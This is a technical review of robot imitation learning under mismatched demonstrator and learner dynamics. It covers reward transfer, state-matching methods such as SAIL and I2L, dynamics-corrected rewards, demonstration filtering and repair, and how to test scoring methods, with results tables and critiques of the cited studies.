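The obstacle is often specifying the demonstrators' dynamics. A laboratory may have a simulator of its old robot arm, but few people could write down which paths a human demonstrator could have taken and how much effort each would have required. Estimating the dynamics from the demonstrations does not solve this, because the recordings contain only the transitions the demonstrators made, not the ones they decided against.

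Even when the dynamics are known exactly, the reward remains ambiguous. Suppose the short route is 1 km long with a climb of 200 m, and the long one is 3 km and flat. If each kilometre lowers the reward by a and each metre of climb lowers it by b, the demonstrated choices imply only that 2a − 200b = 1.39. Both a = 0.69, b = 0 and a = 1.69, b = 0.01 satisfy this. Now suppose the learner can also take a third route, 2 km long with a gentler climb of 180 m. Its reward is 0.69 higher than the long route's under the first pair of values, but 0.11 lower under the second.

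Demonstrators who could take the third route but not the short one would resolve this, because their choices would provide a second equation. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier proofs that a reward can transfer when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Since expert demonstrations are expensive, their method first collects some under each available set of dynamics, then requests more under whichever would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the number of available dynamics, and report needing significantly fewer demonstrations in experiments. This result supports keeping data from demonstrators with unusual bodies for learning a reusable reward, even though the same data can harm a learner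 that imitates the motions directly.

Transferring a reward also adds a source of error. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates error from limited experience of the learner's environment from error in the reward estimated from demonstrations. It argues for estimating the two together, so that the learner's environment already influences what the method learns from the demonstrations.

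It may be acceptable to ignore small differences in dynamics. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a tight upper bound on how much a maximum-entropy learner loses, based on the distance between the two sets of transition probabilities. It also proposes a robust version of the algorithm, which performed more steadily than the standard one under mismatch. Such a bound might apply to an arm with a worn joint, but two arms with different numbers of joints don't share a set of actions to compare.

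### Matching states instead of transitions

Other methods keep all the demonstrations and change what the learner tries to match. Burnwal and colleagues say that when the dynamics differ, the usual choice is to match the states a demonstrator visits rather than its exact sequence of steps. One example is SAIL, from *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019). Liu and colleagues imagine a slow robot in a maze with a demonstration from a fast one. The slow robot can't make the same steps, but it can take the same path.

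SAIL trains a network φ to give high values to demonstrated states and low values to the learner's states, with a limit on how quickly its output can change. In an episode of T steps, the reward for reaching state s′ is

(φ(s′) − average of φ over the demonstrated states)/T

With a perfect φ, these rewards add up to minus the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the learner's states must move for their distribution to match the demonstrator's. This distance shrinks as the learner's states get closer to the demonstrator's, even if none of them coincide. Training can therefore make progress in cases where an ordinary discriminator would perfectly tell the learner's states from the demonstrator's.

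Matching states alone ignores their order, so SAIL also uses a variational autoencoder to predict the demonstrator's next state. An inverse dynamics model converts the prediction into an action, and training penalises the policy for departing from that action. The autoencoder tends to make similar predictions for neighbouring states, so a learner that has strayed slightly still aims for the demonstrated path. However, if the demonstrator is fast, a slow learner may be unable to reach the predicted state in one step, and inverse models are least reliable in such cases.

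Liu and colleagues collected demonstrations on standard simulated bodies and trained learners on altered ones. The table gives average return over 20 trials. GAIL is adversarial imitation learning on states and actions, and AIRL is a version that also learns a reward meant to transfer to other dynamics.

| Learner | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | AIRL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, shorter front legs | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |
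| Ant, twice the density | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| Ant, a tenth of the density | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |
| Swimmer, altered segment lengths | 249 | 228 | 283 | 288 |
| Swimmer, 2.5 times the density | 256 | 255 | 301 | 286 |
| Swimmer, a twentieth of the density | 278 | −4 | 68 | 343 |

SAIL had the highest return in four of the six settings, although Liu and colleagues describe it as leading in all of them. Its largest gain was on the heavy ant, which also had motors with twice the gearing, so this learner may have been able to follow much of the demonstration. SAIL was sensitive to one autoencoder hyperparameter. On the heavy ant, its return was 5,208 when that hyperparameter was 0.1, but 1,921 at 0.01 and 282 at 0.2.

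Liu and colleagues also criticise AIRL's use of rewards that depend only on the state. Their example is a demonstrator that jumps back and forth between two states. No state-only reward makes jumping the best policy, because staying in the state with the higher reward is better, and if the rewards are equal, staying is as good as jumping. They compare this to the repeated cycles of walking and running. The objection is weaker for those tasks if the state includes velocity, because a reward for moving forward then depends only on the state.

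In each setting, all of SAIL's demonstrations came from one kind of body. SAIL did worse than plain adversarial imitation in Cao and colleagues' tests, where most of the demonstrations came from bodies unlike the learner's. Staying close to the demonstrated states hurts when most of those states are on routes the learner can't take.

### Learning from the learner's own best attempts

Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, avoid the inverse model. In their method, I2L, the learner imitates those of its own paths that come closest to the demonstration. It keeps five such paths in a buffer and repeats these steps:

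1. The current policy produces new paths.
2. A network similar to SAIL's φ learns to separate demonstrated states from those in the buffer, and it scores each path by the average value of its states.
3. A new path replaces the worst one in the buffer if it scores higher.
4. AIRL learns a reward that explains the paths in the buffer, and the policy trains on that reward.

Reward learning therefore uses only states and actions that the learner has produced, so it never has to explain an infeasible transition. Gangwani and Peng justify the substitution with a lower bound:

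log-likelihood of the demonstrations ≥ log-likelihood of the buffer − L·W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the demonstrator's and the buffer's states and actions, and L limits how quickly the learned reward can change. Explaining the buffer well while moving it closer to the demonstrations therefore raises a lower bound on the maximum-entropy objective. I2L measures W on states only, because the demonstrations lack actions, and it omits one term of the bound when it updates the buffer, so the bound motivates the algorithm but does not guarantee its result.

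Each experiment used one demonstration of 1,000 states, recorded under normal conditions. The learners trained with half the gravity, twice the body density or three times the joint friction. The table compares I2L with GAIfO, the state-only version of adversarial imitation, at normal and half gravity.

| Body | GAIfO, normal | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, normal | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
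| Half-cheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

At half gravity, I2L kept between 79% and 93% of its normal return on three bodies and about half on the ant. GAIfO lost most of its return on the half-cheetah and the ant but only 4% on the walker, so the effect of the same physical change can depend heavily on the body. The results average eight training runs. They don't include the best return possible at half gravity, so part of the loss may be unavoidable.

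I2L was given only one demonstration, so it had no unsuitable ones to reject. In a mixed dataset, the buffer would move towards whatever states the demonstrators visited most, including those on infeasible routes. A simple way to combine the two approaches would be to sample the demonstrated states in step 2 according to feasibility weights. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* also gives the learner a feasible example to copy, but it trains a separate policy on the learner's body instead of storing paths.

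### Correcting the reward for the difference in dynamics

Another approach adds a term for the difference in dynamics to the reward. Let p_d and p_l be the transition probabilities of the demonstrator and the learner, and let r be the demonstrator's reward. Under the maximum-entropy model, a path's probability is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponentials of its rewards. If the learner's paths are to have the same distribution as the demonstrator's, its reward has to be r + Φ, where

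Φ = log p_d(s′|s, a) − log p_l(s′|s, a)

Suppose a forward command moves the demonstrator 90% of the time and makes its wheels slip 10% of the time, while the learner moves or slips with equal probability. When the learner moves, Φ is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. When it slips, Φ is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The average is −0.51, so the correction discourages commands that affect the two bodies differently. It favours a route where both bodies behave alike, if one is available.

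Two classifiers can estimate Φ without a model of either body. One uses the state, action and next state to predict which body produced a transition, and the other uses only the state and action. The first classifier's output also reflects differences in where the two bodies go and what they try to do. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds from the first's removes those differences and leaves the difference in dynamics.

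In *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2021) add this correction to AIRL's discriminator to learn a reward in a simulator from real-world demonstrations. They tested it in a maze where the learner's wall was wider than the demonstrator's. AIRL's learner stayed at the corner near the goal because the reward was highest there, while the learner with the correction went around the wall. When they scaled the correction down towards zero, their learner failed too.

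They also tested a half-cheetah and an ant with disabled joints. Their method clearly beat six baselines, including SAIL and I2L, in the maze and on the ant, and was about as good as the best of them on the half-cheetah. They ran only three random seeds per method. One baseline inferred the reward on the demonstrator's body and then transferred it to the learner's, but it could practise on the demonstrator's body for only one step for every 30 or 100 steps on the learner's. Its poor results show that this approach needs more access to the demonstrator's environment, but not how well it would work with enough access.

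Kang and colleagues apply the correction to demonstrated transitions, which is a problem when those transitions are infeasible. If p_l is 0, Φ is infinite, so the formula gives an unlimited reward to the demonstrator's action in that state, even though the action takes the learner somewhere else. This conflicts with their statement that the method gives higher rewards to demonstrations that don't exploit the differences in dynamics. In practice, the classifiers' finite outputs and the scaling keep the term bounded.

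*Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a method called DYNAIL, which applies the correction to the learner's own transitions, for which p_l is never 0. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D) + ηΦ, where D is the discriminator's output and η sets the strength of the correction Φ. The classifiers train on the demonstrations and the learner's experience, so the learner doesn't need to practice on the demonstrator's body.

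The method assumes that if the learner can make a transition with some action, the demonstrator can make it with the same action. The demonstrator may be able to do more than the learner, so some demonstrations can still be infeasible. But the assumption fails when the learner has a dead joint in a deterministic simulator. The same command moves the demonstrator's joint but not the learner's, so the demonstrator cannot make the learner's transition and Φ is minus infinity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in such simulators, and they limit the size of Φ to 5.

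They nevertheless tested DYNAIL mainly on bodies of this kind, using 40 demonstrations from one undamaged body. It beat all the baselines on an ant with one or two disabled legs, and its lead was larger with two. It also led on other altered bodies, including a humanoid with a broken abdominal joint and a four-legged robot on a slippery floor. In one task, it outperformed a policy trained with the true reward. That policy had learned to run backwards, where an obstacle blocked it, while the demonstrations showed running forwards.

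To choose η without knowing the reward, they train a policy for each candidate value, then train a new classifier to distinguish its transitions from the demonstrated ones. They keep the policy whose transitions are closest to the demonstrations. On the ant with one disabled leg, closer policies also had higher returns. If the dataset mixed feasible and infeasible demonstrations, this test would also favour closeness to the infeasible ones.

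Their theoretical guarantee limits how far the learned policy would depart from the demonstrations if it ran on the demonstrator's body, but the policy will be used on a different body. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, raise a related objection to modified rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, which shape behaviour in the training environment but do not guarantee good performance after the policy moves to another.

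### Choosing between them

| Approach | Information from the demonstrator | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward learning | States | Some demonstrations are feasible |
| Reward inferred under the demonstrator's dynamics | States, usually actions, and a model or simulator of each body | Demonstrations under varied dynamics, if the reward has to transfer |
| SAIL | States | A good inverse model of the learner |
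| I2L | States | The learner can get close to the demonstrated states |
| Kang and colleagues' correction | States, actions and some practice in the demonstrator's environment | Both bodies accept the same commands |
| DYNAIL | States and actions | Same commands; the learner can do nothing that the demonstrator can't |

Weighting suits datasets that mix demonstrations from several bodies, some similar to the learner's, when the goal is a policy for that learner alone. It is also the practical option for recordings of people, which include no robot commands and come with no reliable model of the demonstrator. The corrections based on Φ can't use such recordings, and they can't directly compare a three-joint arm with a seven-joint one.

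If every demonstration is infeasible, weighting can only favor the least bad ones. SAIL and I2L are better choices in that case, because staying close to a demonstration may be enough to do the task. This works for a slow robot in a maze, but at the bookshelf, the three-joint arm would hit the books if it tried to stay close to the sideways route. A reward for placing the book without a collision would work better for the three-joint arm, but inferring it requires knowing the seven-joint arm's dynamics.

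These options can also be combined. A laboratory with a simulator of its old robot could infer the reward from all the demonstrations under that robot's dynamics, then initialize the new robot's policy using only the feasible ones. This would use the evidence from the steep route without requiring the new robot to copy it.

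## Keeping difficult demonstrations that still teach something

It is easy to overlook that a filter has dropped a demonstration the learner could have used, because the trained policy merely lacks a skill and nothing links that gap to the missing recording. Keeping a demonstration that the learner cannot reproduce is usually easier to notice, since the policy presses against an obstacle or falls over. Wrongful discards have several causes, most of which leave recognisable patterns in the scores.

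### How useful demonstrations get low scores

A demonstration may score poorly because the policy trained to follow it has not practiced enough, as with the kneeling humanoid whose first controller lost its balance. The clearest sign is a score that is still rising when training ends. Comparing scores saved halfway through training and at the end shows this, and any demonstration whose deviation fell noticeably in between is undecided. The motor commands at the moment the learner first departs from the demonstration also help. If a joint is at its maximum speed or torque, the body is probably the limit. If the learner topples with every motor well below its maximum, a better controller might have kept it upright. Later commands are poor evidence because a falling robot often drives its motors to the limit anyway.

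As controllers improve, they can reproduce more demonstrations. In *Humanoid Generative Pre-Training for Zero-Shot Motion Tracking*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 2 billion frames of human movement converted to a robot's body. They report that it follows highly dynamic motions, whereas earlier trackers, with small networks and less data, had to trade agility against generality. A filter based on one of those earlier trackers would probably have rejected motions that the new one can follow.

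A demonstration may also be good apart from one stretch. In a one-step check, its scores stay near 1, drop for a few steps and recover. If 90 steps score 1 and ten consecutive steps score 0.2, the average is still high at 0.92, but the 2026 version of FABCO would discard all 100 steps because ten low scores in a row trigger its rule. When a policy follows the whole demonstration, the gap between the learner and the demonstration stays small until the bad stretch, then grows and may never shrink again. Restarting the learner just after the bad stretch and measuring the gap from there can show whether the later part is usable.

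The learner may be able to reach the same goal by another route. A sign of this is a large gap in the middle of a demonstration whose final state matches the end of a high-scoring one. At the bookshelf, for example, the sideways route puts the book in the same slot as the route over the top. Such a demonstration is a bad guide to the path, but it still correctly shows where the book goes.

The last cause can't be detected from any single score. Suppose 200 demonstrations show an arm picking up a cup, and in 20 of them the arm has to stretch to reach the cup at the far edge of the table. If those 20 score 0.4 and the rest score 0.9, a cut-off at 0.5 keeps 90% of the data but leaves the policy with no examples of reaching the far edge. Sampling by weight keeps those demonstrations but reduces their share from 10% to about 5%. To detect the problem, one has to group the demonstrations by starting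 state and compare each group's share of the total weight before and after scoring.

### How strict a filter should be

Ji, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *ExBody2*, tested strictness on a Unitree G1 humanoid with 1,919 motion-capture sequences from Carnegie Mellon University, which include push-ups, rolls on the ground and somersaults. They trained a policy on all of them and scored each sequence by that policy's tracking error:

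e = 0.1 × (position error in metres) + 0.9 × (joint-angle error in radians)

The score mainly measures the lower body, so that the filter keeps sequences with unusual arm movements. Ji and colleagues then continued training the policy on only the sequences that scored below a threshold and tested it on the full collection. They tried five thresholds from 0.075 to 0.175, and 0.15 gave the lowest errors. At 0.075, mostly static and simple motions remained, and the policy performed poorly on everything else. At 0.175, the training data included unstable motions, which made the policy worse than at 0.15.

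With the filter, the average joint-angle error in simulation fell from 0.136 to 0.108 radians (about 7.8 to 6.2 degrees), and the improvement was almost the same on the real robot. But the error in the robot's speed rose from 0.279 to 0.293 metres per second. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of speeds in the unfiltered data, so the filter removed some useful demonstrations.

They also built two smaller training sets by hand and compared them with the full collection. The set of 50 contains simple actions such as standing and walking. The set of 250 adds arm gestures, running and mild jumps but leaves out extreme motions. The table gives the errors on the full collection and on ACCAD, a separate set of motions that none of the policies trained on.

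| Training set | Speed error, full collection (m/s) | Joint error, full collection (rad) | Speed error, ACCAD (m/s) | Joint error, ACCAD (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple motions | 0.351 | 0.134 | 0.423 | 0.172 |
| 250 moderate motions | 0.283 | 0.115 | 0.353 | 0.142 |
| All 1,919 motions | 0.262 | 0.129 | 0.345 | 0.178 |

The 250 moderate motions, only 13% of the collection, gave the lowest joint errors on both tests, while the full collection gave the lowest speed errors on both. Ji and colleagues conclude that a training set should have varied arm movements and feasible leg movements. That is sensible, but the sets differ in size as well as difficulty, and there was no random set of 250 motions for comparison.

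The averages also hide changes in the motions that matter most here. If a policy cannot do somersaults, failing by slightly more or less changes the average but makes no useful difference. A difficult but feasible jump could get much worse and barely affect the average. As with He and colleagues' filter, a motion may also have a high error only because it is rare in the collection. Ji and colleagues say the best threshold carries over to other datasets when the policy and training conditions are similar, but a different tracker would need a new one.

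Cao and colleagues suggest that some of their policies had lower returns than the demonstrations because there were too few feasible demonstrations. Their swimmer results give this little support, since doubling the number of useful demonstrations from 50 to 100 only changed the return from 76 to 74. A more likely reason is that 91% of the swimmer demonstrations came from bodies whose back joint bends ten times as far as the learner's, so the learner probably could not have matched their average return.

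### Practising hard motions more often, or later

A learner can practise difficult motions more often instead of removing them. He and colleagues did this for their privileged policy, and GMT, a humanoid tracker from 2025, adjusts its sampling during training to balance easy and difficult motions. A filter may still be needed. According to *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025), which introduces a rival tracker called Any2Track, GMT removed a significant portion of the highly dynamic or contact-rich motions from the two collections that both systems use, while Any2Track kept them.

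Extra practice on difficult motions is often combined with filtering, because infeasible motions can otherwise take up most of the practice. Suppose a collection has 940 easy motions that the policy fails 2% of the time, ten difficult ones that it fails 80% of the time, and 50 infeasible ones that it always fails. If the policy practises each motion in proportion to its failure rate, the infeasible motions take 65% of the practice and the difficult ones 10%. Without the infeasible motions, the difficult ones would get 30%. The infeasible motions' share grows during training, because their failure rate stays at 100% while the others fall. One remedy is to sample motions by how much their error has recently fallen, since the policy soon stops improving on infeasible ones.

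According to *Extreme-RGMT* (2026), when highly dynamic motions are mixed into a large collection, the other data may dilute what the policy learns from them, but continuing to train on the difficult motions alone may make the policy worse at those it had already mastered.

Ji and colleagues measured the effect of postponing specialized training. They started with the generalist, a policy trained on the filtered collection, and trained it further on sets of easy, moderate or hard motions. For comparison, they trained other policies from scratch on the same sets, for the same total number of iterations. The table gives the joint-angle errors in radians.

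| Motions | Generalist | Trained from scratch | Generalist with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.104 | 0.084 | 0.077 |
| Moderate | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.076 |
| Hard | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.105 |

Starting with the generalist gave a lower error than starting from scratch at every difficulty level. On the hard motions, the error was about 12% lower. Both policies had trained equally long, so the order of training matters. Ji and colleagues write that this advantage grows with difficulty, but by joint error it was largest on the moderate motions, at about 18%. Further training on the hard motions also raised the speed error from 0.145 to 0.171 metres per second, which was worse than training from scratch (0.163).

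Each specialised policy handles one group of motions, and switching between policies within a session may not be smooth. Still, a demonstration that the policy cannot reproduce at first can become useful later, and filtering only once, at the start, would have prevented this.

### Following only the reachable parts

In *To Follow or not to Follow*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2019) let the learner choose which parts of a demonstration to imitate. Their method, selective imitation learning from observations (SILO), has two policies. The higher-level policy picks one of the next five demonstrated states as a target, and the lower-level policy acts until the learner comes within 2 cm of it. If the lower-level policy succeeds, the higher-level policy gets a reward of 1 and picks the next target. Otherwise, it gets no reward and the attempt ends.

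The higher-level policy earns a point for every target reached, so it does best by visiting as many demonstrated states as it can. A small discount on targets further ahead also discourages skipping. Choosing an unreachable state ends the attempt, so the policy learns to skip such states. The lower-level policy learns by hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever state the learner reached as though it had been the target, so it can improve even before it reaches any of the demonstrated states.

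SILO doesn't need the demonstrator's actions, and it compares the position of the manipulated object instead of the arm's pose. It also doesn't fix when the learner must reach each state, so a learner limited to 25 mm per step can follow a demonstration that moves 40 mm per step by taking more steps. The deviation scores in earlier sections would count this as a failure.

Lee and colleagues tested SILO on tasks that the learner could not do by copying every state. In one, the learner had to push a block, but an obstacle lay across every demonstrated path. In another, the demonstrator's arm carried a block beyond the learner's reach and then brought it to the goal. The learner also had to assemble furniture, and a real Sawyer arm had to push a block around an obstacle after watching a demonstration by a human hand. A trial succeeded if the learner reached the last demonstrated state. The table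 gives the success rate, with the share of demonstrated states reached in brackets.

| Task | Every state in order | Random choice among the next five | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing past an obstacle | 0% (42%) | 13% (17%) | 70% (50%) |
| Pick and place with shorter reach | 0% (68%) | 23% (57%) | 95% (81%) |
| Furniture assembly | 0% (30%) | 10% (20%) | 40% (41%) |
| Pushing on the real arm | Not tested | 10% (20%) | 25% (50%) |

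In the pick-and-place task, the learner never succeeded by following every state in order, so a filter that required this would have dropped all the demonstrations. But the learner could reach 81% of their states, and it completed 95% of the tasks when it learned which states to follow. In a harder version, it had to skip five to nine consecutive states, and it learned about as well once the higher-level policy could look ten states ahead.

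The results on the real arm were much weaker. After 12 hours of training, SILO succeeded on five of 20 test demonstrations and random choice on two, a difference that could easily be chance. Results also varied between the simulated experiments. Success on the pushing task was 70% in the main comparison, which used 20 training demonstrations, but 87% in a separate test with only ten.

Skipping works only if the final state is reachable and the skipped states don't matter. A learner that skips an out-of-reach paint pot and goes straight to the canvas would count as successful under this definition, even though its brush is dry. At the bookshelf, the three-joint arm could pick up the book as shown, skip the sideways stretch and aim for the slot. But it would have to find its own way over the stack, because a sideways demonstration doesn't show that route.

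### Repairing an infeasible demonstration

Repair replaces a demonstration s with the closest path s′ that the learner can follow, meaning the one that minimises Σ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖. A policy trained to follow the demonstration minimises nearly the same sum, so the path it produces during scoring is already a rough repair, and it includes the learner's own actions. Ji and colleagues use a tracking policy in this way. They convert human motion to the robot's proportions, then train a teacher policy that has access to privileged information in simulation to follow the result. The policy for the real robot learns from the teacher's actions.

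The feasible path closest to a demonstration may still fail at the task. The three-joint arm's closest match to a sideways route may run into the books, so a repaired demonstration needs a replay with the objects in place before anyone trains on it.

The simplest way to fix a demonstration that is too fast for the learner is to slow it down. If the same path takes k times as long, all speeds fall by a factor of k and the torques needed for acceleration fall by a factor of k². The torques that hold the arm and its load against gravity don't change, so slowing down doesn't help if the load is too heavy for the arm to hold at rest. It also doesn't help if the path includes points the arm can't reach.

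Some tasks also depend on speed. A block released at 2 metres per second and 45 degrees lands about 41 cm away if it falls back to its release height. Slowed by a factor of 1.6, the throw covers only 16 cm. Slowing a jump is worse, because gravity and the height of the jump determine how long the body stays in the air. A jump that raises the body by 20 cm lasts about 0.4 seconds. At half speed it would last 0.8 seconds, which requires a jump of about 80 cm, so slowing the motion would make it harder.

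It is often better to slow down only the fast part of a demonstration than all of it. The demonstration in the table on replay makes four steps of 40 mm and then four of 10 mm, but the learner can move only 25 mm per step. Slowing the whole demonstration by a factor of 1.6 stretches it from eight steps to 12.8, while slowing only the fast half stretches it to 10.4. Spreading the 200 mm evenly would keep the original eight steps, but it would remove the slow approach at the end, which may be there to keep the gripper from knocking the object over.

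### Correcting people while they record

Getting a feasible demonstration may be easier than repairing an infeasible one, provided the demonstrator learns about the problem in time. Takahashi and colleagues tested this with 15 people using the handheld tool described earlier. Five felt the handle vibrate when a motion scored badly, five saw their path, coloured by feasibility, on a screen after each demonstration, and five had both kinds of feedback.

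Each person inserted a peg 30 times without feedback and 30 times with it. They also traced a circle in eight five-lap demonstrations per condition. Takahashi and colleagues trained a separate policy on each person's data for each condition. The robot attempted the peg task ten times and the circle task five times with each policy. The table gives the success rates.

| Feedback | Peg insertion | Circle tracing |
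|---|---|---|
| Screen and vibration | 90% | 88% |
| Screen only | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration only | 66% | 80% |
| None | 0% | 26.7% |

The policies trained on data collected without feedback also trained without the feasibility filter, which could have made them worse. The missing filter probably explains little of the gap, because in a separate test of the filter, policies trained without it on all the data from people who received both kinds of feedback still succeeded in 88% of attempts on each task.

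The order of the sessions is a more serious problem. Everyone recorded without feedback first, so they had more practice by the time they received it. Practice alone is unlikely to have taught people a speed limit they couldn't see, but it may have made their movements steadier. Starting half the people with feedback would have shown how large this effect was, though it would not have removed it entirely, since they would have remembered the limits when they later recorded without it.

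In the peg task, vibration alone produced the most feasible demonstrations of the three kinds of feedback but the worst policies. Takahashi and colleagues found that these demonstrations varied more from one to the next, which makes them harder to learn from. They suggest that the screen helps people refine the whole motion, while vibration helps them correct their speed immediately. This fits the circle task, where speed was the main fault and vibration alone did better than the screen alone. Participants also rated the circle task as more effortful and frustrating with vibration alone.

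The ranking among the three kinds of feedback is less certain than Takahashi and colleagues' significance tests suggest. They report a significant difference between the screen and vibration on the peg task, but an ordinary test comparing 39 and 33 successes in 50 attempts each gives a p-value of about 0.18. Even this test assumes the 50 attempts are independent, although they come from only five people's policies.

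The headset system *ARCap* warns demonstrators during the motion and shows them a virtual arm that obeys the robot's limits. Takahashi and colleagues write that its feedback improved the success rates of trained policies.

Feedback can also lose useful demonstrations. If a model wrongly marks a difficult motion as infeasible, the handle vibrates and the demonstrator stops making that motion. A filter, by contrast, leaves the recording on disk, where a better model can score it again. It would therefore be sensible to record some demonstrations with the warnings off.

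### Choosing which demonstrator to ask

If there is time or money for only a few more demonstrations, the scores can guide whom to ask. Cao and colleagues choose demonstrator j with probability

p_j = (average score of j's demonstrations) / (sum of these averages over all demonstrators)

If four demonstrators have averages of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, their probabilities of being chosen are 49%, 43%, 5% and 3%, compared with 25% each under uniform choice. On the swimmer, this rule gave a higher return than uniform choice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

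The gain will probably be modest, partly because the rule starts from very little information, with only one demonstration from each demonstrator in the experiment. If one of them scored 0.05 because of an unlucky first attempt, and nobody updated the probabilities, there would be a 58% chance that 20 further requests would all go to the others. Asking everyone for two or three demonstrations first would reduce this risk.

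The rule also measures only how feasible the new demonstrations are likely to be. The demonstrator most similar to the learner may keep supplying what the dataset already has, leaving the far edge of the table uncovered. A demonstrator with a low average may also be able to do better if asked. For example, the seven-joint arm at the bookshelf would score badly if most of its demonstrations went around the books, but its operator could take the route over the top instead.

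It may therefore be better to decide which demonstrations to request before choosing who will give them. Takahashi and colleagues propose running the trained policy in simulation with their learned models, finding the poses from which it is likely to fail, and asking the demonstrator to start from those poses. They have not yet tested this.

### What to do with a low-scoring demonstration

None of these studies compares all the options, so the order below is a judgement based on their separate results and the resources each option requires.

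1. Postpone the demonstration if its deviation was still falling when scoring ended, or if the learner failed without reaching a limit of its body. Give it a weight of 0, train on the rest and score it again with the improved policy.
2. Trim it if only one stretch is infeasible and the learner can get past that stretch another way. Give those steps a weight of 0 and keep the others.
3. Repair it if it is too fast or slightly out of reach and the task doesn't depend on the exact speed or position. Replay the result on the task before using it.
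4. Record it again, with feedback, if it is one of the few from its starting state or if no repair preserves the task.
5. Downweight it if the deviation is small throughout and has no clear cause.

If a demonstrator is available and each attempt takes a minute, recording again should come first because it is quicker than diagnosing the fault. This isn't possible if the data came from the internet or from a robot that no longer exists. Downweighting comes last, partly because it has so little effect in behaviour cloning when no other demonstration visits the same states. Trimming is safer in that case.

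A demonstration that fits none of these cases should get a weight of 0, but the recording is worth keeping. A better controller may be able to follow it, another robot may need it, and anyone who later infers a reward from the data will need the zero-weight demonstrations to avoid selection bias.

At the bookshelf, demonstrations that go over the books but drift a centimetre out of the three-joint arm's plane need only a small repair. For the sideways demonstrations, it is best to ask the seven-joint arm's operator to demonstrate the route over the top. If the operator is unavailable, the learner can use the start of each sideways demonstration, up to the point where it leaves the plane, and take the book's final position as its goal.

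## Testing whether the scoring helped

A scoring method may rank the demonstrations wrongly, or it may rank them correctly without producing a better policy. Comparing final returns doesn't show which failure occurred, so it is best to test the score first and then its effect on the learner.

### Planting demonstrations with known answers

Testing a score requires demonstrations whose feasibility is already known. The feasible ones should be recordings of the learner doing the task, with the actions removed and the recordings processed in the same way as the other demonstrations. They should include difficult motions and should not come from the data used to train the dynamics model.

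Infeasible demonstrations can be made by exceeding a known limit by a known amount. If the learner can move at most 25 mm per step, playing a recording 1.6 times faster turns a 20 mm step into an infeasible 32 mm, but a 10 mm step into a feasible 16 mm. The test should include both kinds, because otherwise a score that penalised every sped-up recording would seem to detect infeasibility. A few clumsy runs on the learner's own body are also useful, and they should score high because they are feasible.

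The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a common measure of separation. It is the probability that a random feasible demonstration scores higher than a random infeasible one, so it is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. AUC ignores the cut-off, so it is also useful to measure how many demonstrations of each kind the filter keeps. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the feasible demonstrations and removes 90% of the infeasible ones. From 100 of each, it keeps 90 feasible and 10 infeasible. From 100 feasible and 1,000 infeasible, it keeps 90 feasible and 100 infeasible, so more than half of the filtered set is infeasible.

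Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, ran a test of this kind with successes and failures instead of feasible and infeasible motions. Their selection method, QoQ, chose 100 recordings from a set of 100 successes and 100 failures of a simulated arm trying to put a can in a bin. Successes supplied 99.4% of the selected steps, compared with 55.4% of all steps. On a real arm grasping bananas, the figures were 83.6% and 58.7%. In both tests, QoQ kept as many recordings as there were successes, a number nobody would know for a new dataset.

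### Repeating the scoring

The next check is to score the dataset again with a policy trained for longer or with a second dynamics model. A second model built from the robot's known limits is a stronger check than one trained on the same random motion, which has the same gaps as the first.

Lee and colleagues compared rankings from three random seeds using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree. QoQ had a W of 0.77, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.66 between pairs of rankings. Behavior Retrieval, which selects data by similarity, had a W of 0.33. Three unrelated rankings give about 0.33 on average, so Behavior Retrieval's rankings agreed no better than chance.

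In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) had several methods select 45 of 4,500 demonstrations for each task, then repeated the selection with another seed. For methods that train a model on the candidates, the two selections shared roughly 26 to 32 of their 45 demonstrations, or 40% to 55% of all the demonstrations in either selection. A method this unstable may still choose useful data, but its score for any single demonstration means little. A stable method can also be inaccurate, since its model can make the same mistake every time.

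Someone should watch the borderline demonstrations and replay them on the learner. A sample of the demonstrations that the filter discarded is also worth replaying. If all 20 demonstrations in a sample fail, up to 14% of the discarded group could still be feasible, at 95% confidence. For each replay, the tester should record whether the task succeeded and how closely the learner followed each step.

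### Five training sets

The second test trains the same kind of policy on different sets of demonstrations. The scored set is the weighted or filtered one.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Scored set and all demonstrations | The total effect of scoring, including the effect of using less data |
| Scored set and a set with as many dropped at random | Whether the score chose the right demonstrations |
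| Scored set and the learner's own demonstrations only | Whether data from other bodies adds anything |
| Truly feasible set and all demonstrations | How much a perfect filter would gain |
| Truly feasible set and scored set | The cost of the score's mistakes |

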